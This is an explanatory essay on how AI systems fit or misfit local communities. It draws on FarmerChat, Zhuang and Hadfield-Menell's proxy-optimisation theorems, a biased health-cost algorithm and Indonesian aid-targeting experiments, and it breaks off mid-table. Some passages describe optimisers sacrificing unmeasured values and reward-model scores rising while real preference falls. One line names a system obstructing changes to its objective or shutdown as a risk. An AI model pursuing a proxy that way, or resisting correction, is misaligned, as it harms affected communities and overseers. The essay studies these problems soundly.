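# Value misalignment and missing context when AI is deployed in local communities

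## What it means for an AI system to fit a community

Developers usually build an AI system for many places, and a system that does well on average can still do badly in one village, clinic or school. It may pursue something that the people there do not want, or it may lack the local knowledge it needs to deliver what they do want. Computer scientists, designers and scholars of development have studied how to tell these two failures apart, how to repair each, and who gets to judge the result.

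FarmerChat, an advice app for small farmers, can go wrong in both ways. The non-profit Digital Green launched it in 2023, and it has more than 400,000 users in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Brazil, according to AIKosh's *FarmerChat*, a page on an Indian government portal. A farmer asks a question, usually aloud. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into text, the software searches a store of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

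An error in the first step, speech recognition, carries into the steps that follow. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight AI deployments, gives the example of a recogniser that confuses "mushroom" with "masoor", the word for red lentil. The search and the writing then work as designed, but for the wrong crop. In early use of FarmerChat, mix-ups between similar-sounding words did lead to wrong advice, even though the farmer and Digital Green both wanted good advice about the crop in the field.

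The other danger is that the system has the wrong aim. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the government promotes natural farming, which uses no synthetic chemicals. An agricultural expert on the project told the researchers that Digital Green loads only the state's documents for users there: "We would never even call the general knowledge base." Without this restriction, the system could well have given a farmer with a pest problem the name of a pesticide, which would be sound general agronomy but contrary to the state's programme.

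The policy is less absolute than the expert made it sound. According to CEEW's *What drives natural farming adoption in Andhra Pradesh*, a report from an Indian think tank, the programme began in 2016 and aims to move all six million of the state's farmers to natural methods by 2031. The Hans India's *CM targets natural farming expansion in state by 2031* gives a smaller target of four million and a current figure of 1.8 million. Meanwhile, the state supplies fertiliser on a large scale. According to The Week's *Andhra CM Naidu orders crackdown on fertiliser black market* (2025), officials had delivered more than 200,000 tonnes of urea in one season, and the chief minister also called for a gradual end to chemical fertiliser. In the same week he promised urea to every farmer, according to The Week's *Andhra CM assures farmers of urea supply* (2025). A farmer may therefore want advice about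 a product that the state delivers but its natural-farming documents presumably do not recommend.

### The terms

An objective is what a developer builds or trains a system to maximise, such as a score, a prediction target or a rating by human judges. It is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. For instance, Digital Green cares about farmers' livelihoods, but a developer could far more easily count how many answers farmers mark as helpful.

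A community is a group of people who share a place, an institution or a practice, and who have their own norms. Norms are members' expectations of one another's behavior, which they back with approval or complaint. For example, a village may expect a family with two incomes not to claim relief, even if the official form allows it.

Value misalignment means that a system pursues an objective that differs from what the community values, or that it weighs the same values differently. Differences in weighting matter in practice because outright opposition is rare. For example, a yield-maximising adviser and a natural farmer may both aim for a harvest and healthy soil, but differ in how much of one they would give up for the other. Missing context means that the system pursues an aim the community accepts but lacks the local facts, language, rules or working conditions needed to achieve it.

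Fit is the degree to which a system's aims, outputs and effects suit a particular community. Assessing it requires the community's own judgement, because an agronomist can mark an answer correct that nobody in the village would act on. It also requires other evidence, because a farmer can be pleased with an answer that later ruins her crop.

### Why better data does not repair a wrong aim

We can distinguish missing context from value misalignment by imagining that the system has every local fact but keeps the same objective. The problem was missing context if the bad advice would disappear, and value misalignment if the advice would stay the same or become more confident.

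An AI system's objective gives advice a in local situation s a score, O(a, s), while V(a, s) is the worth of that advice to the community. The system uses its data about s to pick the advice with the highest expected O. Better data improves its estimate of s, so on average its choices score higher on O. But the system doesn't use V to choose, so V rises along with O only where the two rank the options alike.

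For example, suppose a spray saves 90% of a crop, traps save 80%, and the adviser's objective is the share of the crop saved. The community subtracts 30 points from the spray for harm to the soil and the loss of a chemical-free certificate, so it values the spray at 60 and the traps at 80. A poorly informed adviser cannot tell which remedy works better and recommends each half the time, which gives an average of 85 on the objective and 70 on the community's scale. With better data, the adviser learns that the spray saves more of the crop and recommends it every time. The objective rises to 90, and the community's result falls to 60. The difference in weights does damage only because it changes the order of the options. If the community subtracted only 5 points, it would still rank the spray first (85 against 80), and the better data would help everyone.

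Evidence of what people value is one kind of data that can help improve an AI system's objective. Someone has to use it to rewrite the objective, and must first decide whose values to collect.

The boundary between missing context and value misalignment is not always sharp, and the pesticide answer could fall on either side. If Digital Green meant its adviser to stay within state policy and the adviser lacked the policy document, the wrong answer would be a case of missing context, since local rules count as local knowledge. If the adviser was optimizing for yield regardless of policy, the same answer would be value misalignment, and adding the document to the store would change nothing unless the system was also instructed to obey it. The actual repair, a restricted set of documents, works in either case, which makes it a good engineering choice but means we can't tell from the repair alone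 which failure it prevented.

### Four situations and their repairs

Crossing the two questions gives four situations.

| | Local knowledge present | Local knowledge absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim right** | A farmer in Andhra Pradesh asks about leaf borers and gets advice on traps and bird perches. *Repair:* none for now; keep the documents current and check results. | A speech recogniser confuses "mushroom" with "masoor". *Repair:* local recordings, word lists, tests on local speech. |
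| **Aim wrong** | An adviser identifies the pest correctly and recommends an effective pesticide to a farmer committed to natural methods (hypothetical). *Repair:* change the objective, after asking the people affected. | A language model works badly in an Indigenous language whose speakers care more about control of their language data than about access to the model. *Repair:* agree on the aim first; collect data only on the speakers' terms, or do not build. |

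The leaf-borer case comes from *Ask, and they receive*, a case study by ISDM, an Indian school of management for the development sector. Vemula Padmavathi, who grows paddy on one acre, uploaded a photograph and received suggestions for sticky traps, pheromone traps and perches for birds that eat the borers. She was pleased with the suggestions, but the article gives no figure for her harvest, so their effect is unknown. A case can also move out of that cell. Digital Green's head of products told ISDM that the app can now also answer from sources beyond its curated documents, and gave the example of a farmer who wants a pesticide recommendation. He was describing the app in general, and Andhra Pradesh may be an exception. If it is not, Padmavathi could get a different kind of answer next season.

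The usual technical remedy, collecting more data, does the most harm in the case of Indigenous languages. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers extend language models to many languages on the assumption that everyone should have such technology in their first language. Developers then measure the gaps in performance, and one way to close a gap is to collect more language data. Some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities give priority to managing their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that one generation can pass it to the next. For them the dispute is over the collection of data, and a more accurate model would not make up for it.

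Contextualisation is the general term for changing a system's objective, knowledge or use to suit a particular community. A team can do much of the work on knowledge with recordings, documents and a local expert, but changing the objective requires someone with the standing to say what it should be.

### Kinds of harm

When an AI system fits a community poorly, the damage takes four main forms. The first is misallocated help, where money, places or attention go to people whom the community would not have put first. The second is poor service, which is more familiar to engineers. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues cite research in which language models gave less accurate and less relevant answers to users outside the West. They also warn of a third form, the loss of local practice when a system sidelines knowledge that its documents do not contain, and a fourth, the loss of trust in the system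 and the institution behind it.

Each of these harms can fall in more than one cell of the table. Aid can reach the wrong people, for example, because a formula defines need wrongly or because a correct formula runs on outdated records. The harms also differ in how easily anyone can count them. A researcher can compare a list of aid recipients with a village's own list, or compare error rates between languages, but has no similar record of a farming practice that young people stop learning. Berman and colleagues add that some of these effects have no common unit, so no calculation can show whether better speech recognition outweighs a loss of control over a language. They conclude that developers are badly placed to weigh such effects and that communities should lead. This conclusion does not quite follow from the lack of a common unit, since communities lack one too, but communities at least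 bear the result.

### Where the ideas come from

Designers worked on this problem well before language models existed. Starting in the late 1980s, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design, a method in which designers account for human values throughout their work. Designers consider both direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who live with its effects. They repeat three kinds of investigation: conceptual (who has a stake, which values are involved and where they conflict), empirical (what those people need, do and care about) and technical (how existing tools help or hinder those values and how to design better ones). Le Dantec and colleagues objected that a list of values fixed in advance can hide the ones that matter in a given case. Manders-Huits objected that the method defines a value as whatever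 people consider important in life, which fails to distinguish preferences from moral values. This objection applies with some force to any AI system whose developers use ratings to learn what people value.

One Laptop per Child, a project to supply cheap laptops to schoolchildren in poorer countries, is a well-known failure of context. According to Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, the laptops were often underused or used for games because teachers had no training, nobody had adapted the curriculum, and schools lacked electricity and internet access. Few people would object to the aim of better schooling. Scholars of technology in development concluded from the project that technology amplifies the intent and capacity an institution already has but cannot replace them.

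Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, brought this line of thought to machine learning. Computer scientists prize abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The authors name five traps that follow when the part ignored is society:

- Framing trap: designers model the tool and leave out the people and institutions whose decisions produce the outcome.
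- Portability trap: a solution made for one social setting misleads or does harm in another.
- Formalism trap: a formula replaces an idea such as fairness, whose full meaning is contested and depends on procedure and context.
- Ripple effect trap: nobody considers how the tool will change the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- Solutionism trap: designers overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

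The portability trap is the closest to missing context. A study by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich illustrates it. Engineers in France developed light bulbs and generators for a development project in West Africa, but the equipment failed there. The engineers had considered different electrical sockets but not how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. The formalism trap is closer to value misalignment, because choosing a formula for fairness settles a question that the people concerned may still be arguing about.

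### Alignment as a relation

Selbst and colleagues also argue that fairness is a property of a social system, such as a court, and that no tool used in the court can be fair on its own. They consider software that scores defendants before trial. A vendor may guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay under some limit if the court applies certain thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time. When they don't, the court is no longer applying the thresholds in the guarantee, and if a judge departs from the scores more readily in some types of case, the guarantee may be worthless.

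*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) extends the argument from fairness to values in general, using a case from child welfare. A research team introduced a model to flag high-risk cases, and it was more accurate than the existing practice. Caseworkers overrode it more often than its accuracy seemed to justify, for reasons the team was still investigating when it published. The more accurate model did not automatically make the whole system better. The case leaves open whether the caseworkers were being stubborn or had information about the families that the model lacked.

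Later writers have included the setting in the definition of alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that must work in diverse contexts and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. One person classified the papers, which were in English and mainly from computer science, so the definition is best read as a summary of how computer scientists now use the term. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, make the more practical proposal that developers specify what they are aligning (knowledge, skills or behaviours, with values under behaviours), whether it should hold everywhere or only at a certain time and place, and whether it is for one person, a community or everyone. They argue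 that most existing work aims at general behaviour for everyone.

On this view, whether FarmerChat is aligned depends on where it is used. The pesticide recommendation suits a region whose agriculture department endorses the product, but it would stop suiting that region if the department withdrew its endorsement, even if the software stayed the same. Varshney and colleagues hope that a narrower audience will also have fewer conflicts of value, perhaps few enough to need no further mediation. Andhra Pradesh gives some reason to doubt this. Even within that one state, some farmers have adopted natural methods while others rely on urea, and people dispute whose values should count. An adviser that draws only on the natural-farming documents favors one side of that dispute.

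## How a fixed objective leaves out what a community values

An objective can favour one side of a dispute even when nobody intended it to, because developers have to build it from things they can measure. A system that maximises the objective can then sacrifice whatever the developers left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which this is certain to leave people worse off than before the system started.

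### The model

The model has one person, the principal, and a machine that acts on the principal's behalf. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, so a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …). The principal's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so once the machine has used up the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

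The principal cannot describe all L attributes to the machine, because there are too many to list or because some are too hard to measure. The machine therefore gets a proxy P that depends on only J of them (J < L) and leaves out the rest, the unmentioned attributes. P is the machine's only connection to U. From some initial state, the machine changes the world step by step within the resource limit, eventually raising P as high as it can go.

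Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system, the software that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers settle for a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality. In this model, the system makes no mistakes about how to raise its proxy, so any harm comes from value misalignment rather than missing context.

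### Two theorems

By Theorem 1, if a machine optimizes a continuous proxy that increases with each of its J attributes, and the state converges to a point z, then zₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k, meaning that each attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the machine has settled at z and some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves P unchanged, because P does not depend on k, and frees some resources, because C rises with every attribute. The machine can use those resources to raise a mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is within the limit and has a higher P than z, which contradicts the assumption that the machine pushes P as high as possible.

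Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this end state need not be bad. The principal may still be better off if the floors on the unmentioned attributes are high enough, or if the principal cares little about those attributes.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which a loss is certain. Optimisation is "u-costly" if it is bound to bring the principal's utility down to u or lower in the long run. The theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. Loosely, this set is compact if a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The set is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every continuous and increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a level B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ is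 below B.

The argument that compactness leads to loss resembles the first proof. If the set of states worth u or more is compact, one of them has the highest P. The machine can then lower k a little further and raise a mentioned attribute, provided the floor allows it. This gives a higher P than any state in the set, so a machine that pushes P to its limit must leave the set. If u is the utility of the initial state, the principal ends up no better off than at the start. If u is lower, the principal ends up worse off. With low enough floors, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

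A loss is therefore certain if the proxy is incomplete and stays fixed, the machine optimises it fully, the compactness condition holds, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Ordinary diminishing returns are usually enough for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. Compactness follows if sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed for an extra unit never approach zero.

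### One proxy, two communities

The following example uses the paper's model with illustrative figures. The four attributes, the proxy and the resource limit, which caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100, come from the paper's recommender example. The states, the floor of zero for each attribute and the second community are added here. Suppose two online communities use the same recommender, whose proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality. One community weighs all four attributes equally, and the other gives well-being three times the weight of each of the others.

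| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Community with equal weights | Community that triples well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4, 8), the start | 6 | 18 | 34 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the end | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, and the last row is the end state that Theorem 1 predicts. Both communities finish below where they began, but between the first and second rows the equal-weights community gains 2 points while the other loses 4. A developer who tested the recommender at that stage, and only with the equal-weights community, would conclude that it was working well. For that community the result would be the best possible, since no possible state is worth more than 20 on its weights. The other community had little to gain from any change, since it started at 34 and its best possible state is worth 34.6.

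Even for the equal-weights community, the harm comes late. Suppose that between the second and third rows the recommender keeps revenue equal to engagement quality, and diversity equal to well-being. The community's value then falls back to its starting level of 18 only when the proxy reaches about 13.4, or 94% of its maximum. A team that watched the proxy and occasionally checked on the community could see good results for most of the proxy's rise.

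Adding the two missing attributes to the proxy would not be enough to protect both communities. If the proxy counted all four equally, the recommender would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the community that cares most about well-being would still lose 4 points. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI agent runs a restaurant's budget and kitchen. The agent's objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on each. If the objective trades them off wrongly, the plan that scores best can be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

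### What the remedies demand

One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing the unmentioned attributes. If they stay at their initial values, and P matches U on the mentioned attributes, then any increase in P also increases U. In the recommender example, holding diversity at 4 and well-being at 8 uses 80 of the 100 units. The machine's best use of the other 20 is to set revenue and engagement quality at 3.16 each. Both communities gain, but only by 0.3 points.

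To apply this remedy, a deployer would have to keep a system from affecting things that nobody has listed or measured. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by limiting how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that this will remain hard to do reliably. The remedy also rules out much useful work. An AI farm adviser that had to leave soil, water use and the division of labour exactly as they were could suggest little.

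The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, the principal reviews what has happened and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. Updating alone does not help, because in the worst case the machine destroys a large amount of some unmentioned attribute between two reviews for a negligible gain in P, so the only guarantee against a loss is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that between reviews it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as much as it must to raise a mentioned one.

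When the machine is efficient, the principal can build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. By the paper's Theorem 3, if these sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest, any small enough change that raises P also raises U. The principal can repeat this step, choosing the attributes afresh each time, until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal.

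In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is its weight divided by twice its current level. At the start, revenue has the highest sensitivity for both communities, at 0.25. For the community that gives well-being triple weight, well-being is second at 0.19, so a proxy with room for two attributes should contain revenue and well-being. For the equal-weights community, well-being is last at 0.06. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal for the equal-weights community, and the deployer should switch the machine off. For the other community, well-being is then three times as sensitive as any other attribute, and the deployer should tell the machine to restore it.

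Updating asks a lot of a deployer:

- It must know the current level of every attribute, including those that were too hard to measure to go into the proxy.
- It must know how much people care about each attribute now, since sensitivities change as the world does.
- The system must change things slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- The system must not obstruct attempts to change its objective or stop it.

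The second demand is harder to meet in a community than in the model. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal knows their own utility and is limited only in what they can convey to the machine. A company that deploys a system in someone else's village does not know the village's utility, so it would have to keep asking the residents what they value. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which discusses the objectives of the most advanced AI systems, makes the less demanding recommendation that developers treat metrics as fallible evidence, stress-test them under changed conditions and revise them after failures. This is easier to organise than scheduled reviews, but it means that people have to suffer a failure before the metrics are revised.

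Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others constant. If U and C have the usual diminishing-returns shape, the process converges on the best possible state. Neither remedy guarantees this alone, but combining them requires meeting the conditions of both.

### How far the theorems reach

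The model has a single principal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the combination of several people's preferences to future work, so applying their results to communities is an inference. It seems safe enough for the end state, where a fixed and incomplete proxy pushed to its limit harms every community, provided that each has a utility function of the required kind and the floors are low enough. The theorems do not show who gains and who loses before that point, where most real systems presumably operate. Applying them to a community also assumes that it has one set of weights, though its members may well disagree.

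The model's assumption of strong optimisation also matters. A recommender that constantly adjusts its rankings to get more clicks fits that assumption fairly well, but an advice app that answers one question at a time does not. There is some evidence that gains turn into losses in the same way even before optimisation reaches its limit. When developers train a language model against a reward model (a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer), the predicted score can keep rising while people's actual preference for the outputs falls, according to *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*.

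### How much a designer would have to specify

In a more recent theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to convey about their preferences before a fixed objective was safe to give to a very capable agent. They consider objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist, rather than objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

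Their safety threshold lies between two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an agent that understands the world completely and pursues an arbitrary objective, which could lead it to rearrange the world in ways nobody would want. An agent given a poor proxy for the designer's wishes can end up closer to the second baseline because it is competent.

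In simplified notation, the main result is I ≥ D/p, where I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger, because circumstances may rule out any particular safe outcome, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

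These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are more regular than that. A farmer who objects to one pesticide will probably object to a similar one, so a few answers can cover many cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with identical value, and argue that the requirement stays very large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. Until then, the result is less reliable as an estimate of how much a community would have to specify than as evidence that a fixed objective becomes riskier as systems become more capable.

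Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy optimised to some degree will beat the uninformed baseline, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early. The theorem shows that a suitable degree of optimisation exists, but not what it is. That degree can also differ between communities. In the recommender example, (5, 5, 5, 5) is the ideal place to stop for one community and already too far for the other. Marklund and colleagues consider continually updating the objective a possible remedy but leave open when it would work.

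### Health costs as a proxy for health need

A far simpler system with little optimising power did measurable harm. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra attention to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, which predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

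The algorithm predicted costs similarly for Black and white patients, who went on to cost $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and at the 97th percentile they had 26% more chronic illnesses. This happened because Black patients received less care, and so cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper lists possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Average costs alone would be misleading, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had more active chronic illnesses (1.9 each, compared with 1.2).

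Better data would not have solved the problem, because it would only have made the cost forecast more accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Still, the choice of cost was not careless, since cost correlates closely with illness, the programme exists partly to save money, and the rest of the industry used cost too.

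To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
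| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three algorithms are similarly accurate by the usual measures, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold on the original algorithm's list with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups near the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%, well above what any of the trained algorithms achieved, probably in part because the simulation used recorded illnesses, while an algorithm has to predict them.

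Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

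In this case cost was a distorted measure of what people wanted, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model some things are measured accurately and others not at all. The case does support what they say about updating. Replacing the label was comparatively easy once someone noticed the problem, but noticing it took researchers who had health records to compare with the algorithm's scores, and who had what they describe as unusual access to its inputs, outputs and objective. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy because it gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight. But few people would dispute that a programme for patients with complex needs should put sicker patients first, whereas a village may reject the definition of poverty in a formula that selects households for aid.

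## Aid targeting where the formula and the village define poverty differently

Indonesia's government paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households during economic crises, starting in 2005 and again in 2008. Officials and neighbourhood leaders listed possible recipients, and officials then scored each household with a formula. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–2006, 45% of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47% of poor households got nothing. Villagers protested against the results, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government's statistics bureau to compare the formula with the villagers' own judgement.

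### How a proxy means test works

Most poor people in developing countries work informally and have no record of their earnings, so many governments estimate a household's standard of living from things a survey worker can see. This is called a proxy means test, and at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

To build the Indonesian version, the government took existing surveys that recorded both what households owned and what they consumed. It then used regression to fit a formula for each district:

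predicted consumption per person = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₉x₄₉

The formula's inputs are 49 indicators, such as roof type, motorbike ownership, household size and the education of the household head. Enumerators recorded them door to door, and the households with the lowest predicted consumption received the aid.

The test uses the indicators to approximate consumption, and consumption to approximate need. The first approximation was rough, since the formulas explained on average 48% of the variation in consumption. For example, if a family's main earner has fallen ill but the family still owns a large house, the formula may overestimate its consumption because it is missing the context of the illness. But if villagers think that a widow needs help more than a married couple who consume the same amount, the problem is value misalignment.

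Machine learning changes only the first approximation. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict consumption per person in Bangladesh from 1,578 statistics on mobile phone use, including calls, contacts, movements and data use. The inputs and fitting method are new, but the model has the same target as the Indonesian formula, so it is an incomplete proxy in the same way.

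### The experiment in 640 villages

Alatas and colleagues chose one neighbourhood, with an average of 54 households, in each of 640 villages across three provinces. Selected households received a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. The researchers fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood in advance and randomly assigned the neighbourhoods to three methods:

- **Formula (209 neighbourhoods).** Enumerators surveyed every household and the proxy means test chose the recipients.
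- **Community (214).** Residents ranked all the households at a meeting, and the poorest on their list received the money.
- **Hybrid (217).** Residents ranked the households first. Enumerators then visited those at the bottom, one and a half times as many as there were places, and the formula chose among them.

At each ranking meeting, a facilitator first helped residents list what distinguishes poor households from better-off ones. He then hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best-off, and held up cards naming two households. Residents said which was better off, and he pinned the cards to the string in that order. He added the remaining households one at a time, which took about an hour and forty minutes on average. Nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid.

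The researchers had surveyed a sample of households shortly beforehand, so they could compare each list with actual consumption. They set the poverty line at about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices, and counted an error whenever a poor household was excluded or a household above the line was paid. The formula misclassified 30% of households and missed 52% of the poor, so the official method was weak even by its own definition of poverty. The community and hybrid methods each had error rates about 3 percentage points higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

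Most of the extra errors involved households near the line. Among the very poorest, the community method did about as well as the formula, and possibly slightly better. In a simulation of a monthly transfer of 100,000 rupiah (about $10), the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% under the formula and to 32.0% under the community method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The difference in satisfaction was much larger. Under the formula, 57% of neighbourhood heads thought the method appropriate, compared with 94% under the community method. Heads received an average of 4.3 complaints under the formula and 1.7 under the community method. Residents in the community group also wanted fewer changes to the list. It is less clear whether people liked the list itself or liked having a local process. Satisfaction was no higher where more residents had attended, and did not depend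 on how closely the community's list resembled the formula's. Alatas and colleagues take the second result as a sign that knowing there had been a local process mattered, though the fact that residents wanted fewer changes suggests that the list mattered too.

The researchers tested whether local leaders were using the process to reward their friends, which might have explained why villagers liked it. They opened half of the community and hybrid meetings to everyone and limited the others to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. Error rates were the same in both kinds of meeting. Leaders and their relatives were also about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money under the community method than under the formula. This is good evidence against elite capture in a one-off programme worth $3 per household, but weaker evidence of what leaders would do with larger sums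 or after some practice.

### Which method wins depends on the yardstick

Before the experiment, the researchers asked residents in private to rank some of their neighbours from poorest to richest. They also asked the neighbourhood head for a ranking and asked each household to place itself on a six-step ladder. The table shows how closely each method's list matched these measures, where 1 is a perfect match. The community and hybrid figures are the formula's average plus each method's estimated effect.

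| Yardstick | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula does better on the first measure and worse on the other three. The second comparison is a little circular, because a public ranking by neighbours ought to resemble their private rankings. The last row is more persuasive, because people at the meetings had no obvious reason to reproduce other people's ratings of themselves. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling moral judgements about aid, describes community targeting as trading accuracy for legitimacy. That is fair if accuracy is judged by consumption, but whether it should be is in dispute.

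Villagers could have departed from consumption because they lacked context about what their neighbours consumed. But residents' private rankings predicted consumption even after the researchers accounted for all the variables in the formula, so residents knew something that the formula did not capture. Tiredness is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The researchers had randomised the order in which households were ranked, and under the community method the first household was about 6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last. The estimate is imprecise and the hybrid meetings showed no such pattern, but an effect of that size could account for much of the 3-point gap in errors. Tiredness would not explain why the community's list agreed so much better with people's views of themselves and their neighbours.

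The remaining explanation is that villagers define poverty differently from the formula. The researchers compared how villagers at the meetings ranked households with the same consumption per person. They ranked households headed by widows about 11 percentage points poorer, and larger households as better off, presumably because larger households share costs. The formula made neither adjustment. Ethnic minorities were ranked about 5 points poorer than others at the same consumption, the opposite of what discrimination would produce, although an average across villages can hide mistreatment in some of them. In private, residents also ranked households with a disabled or seriously ill member as poorer, but this did not carry over to the public ranking.

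Alatas and colleagues conclude that there is no case for their hybrid. Its error rate on consumption matched the community method's, and residents were about as dissatisfied with it as with the formula. The researchers had designed the final check to stop leaders from favouring their friends, but leaders were not doing so. The check mainly moved the list away from the residents' own view of who was poor. The researchers suggest that the reverse order might work better, with the formula producing a list and the community adding very poor households that the formula missed.

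### Larger stakes and a whole country

The payment was only $3, and villagers might not be as fair with larger sums. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, addresses this question with two later Indonesian programmes. In 2010–2011 the government randomly assigned 200 villages to a proxy means test and 100 to community targeting for a programme that paid almost $1,000 per household over six years. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, villages across the country chose recipients for emergency payments of up to about $186 each, which more than 8 million households had received by November.

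| Programme | Fall in the odds of selection when consumption doubles | How much more recipients consumed than those a simulated formula would choose |
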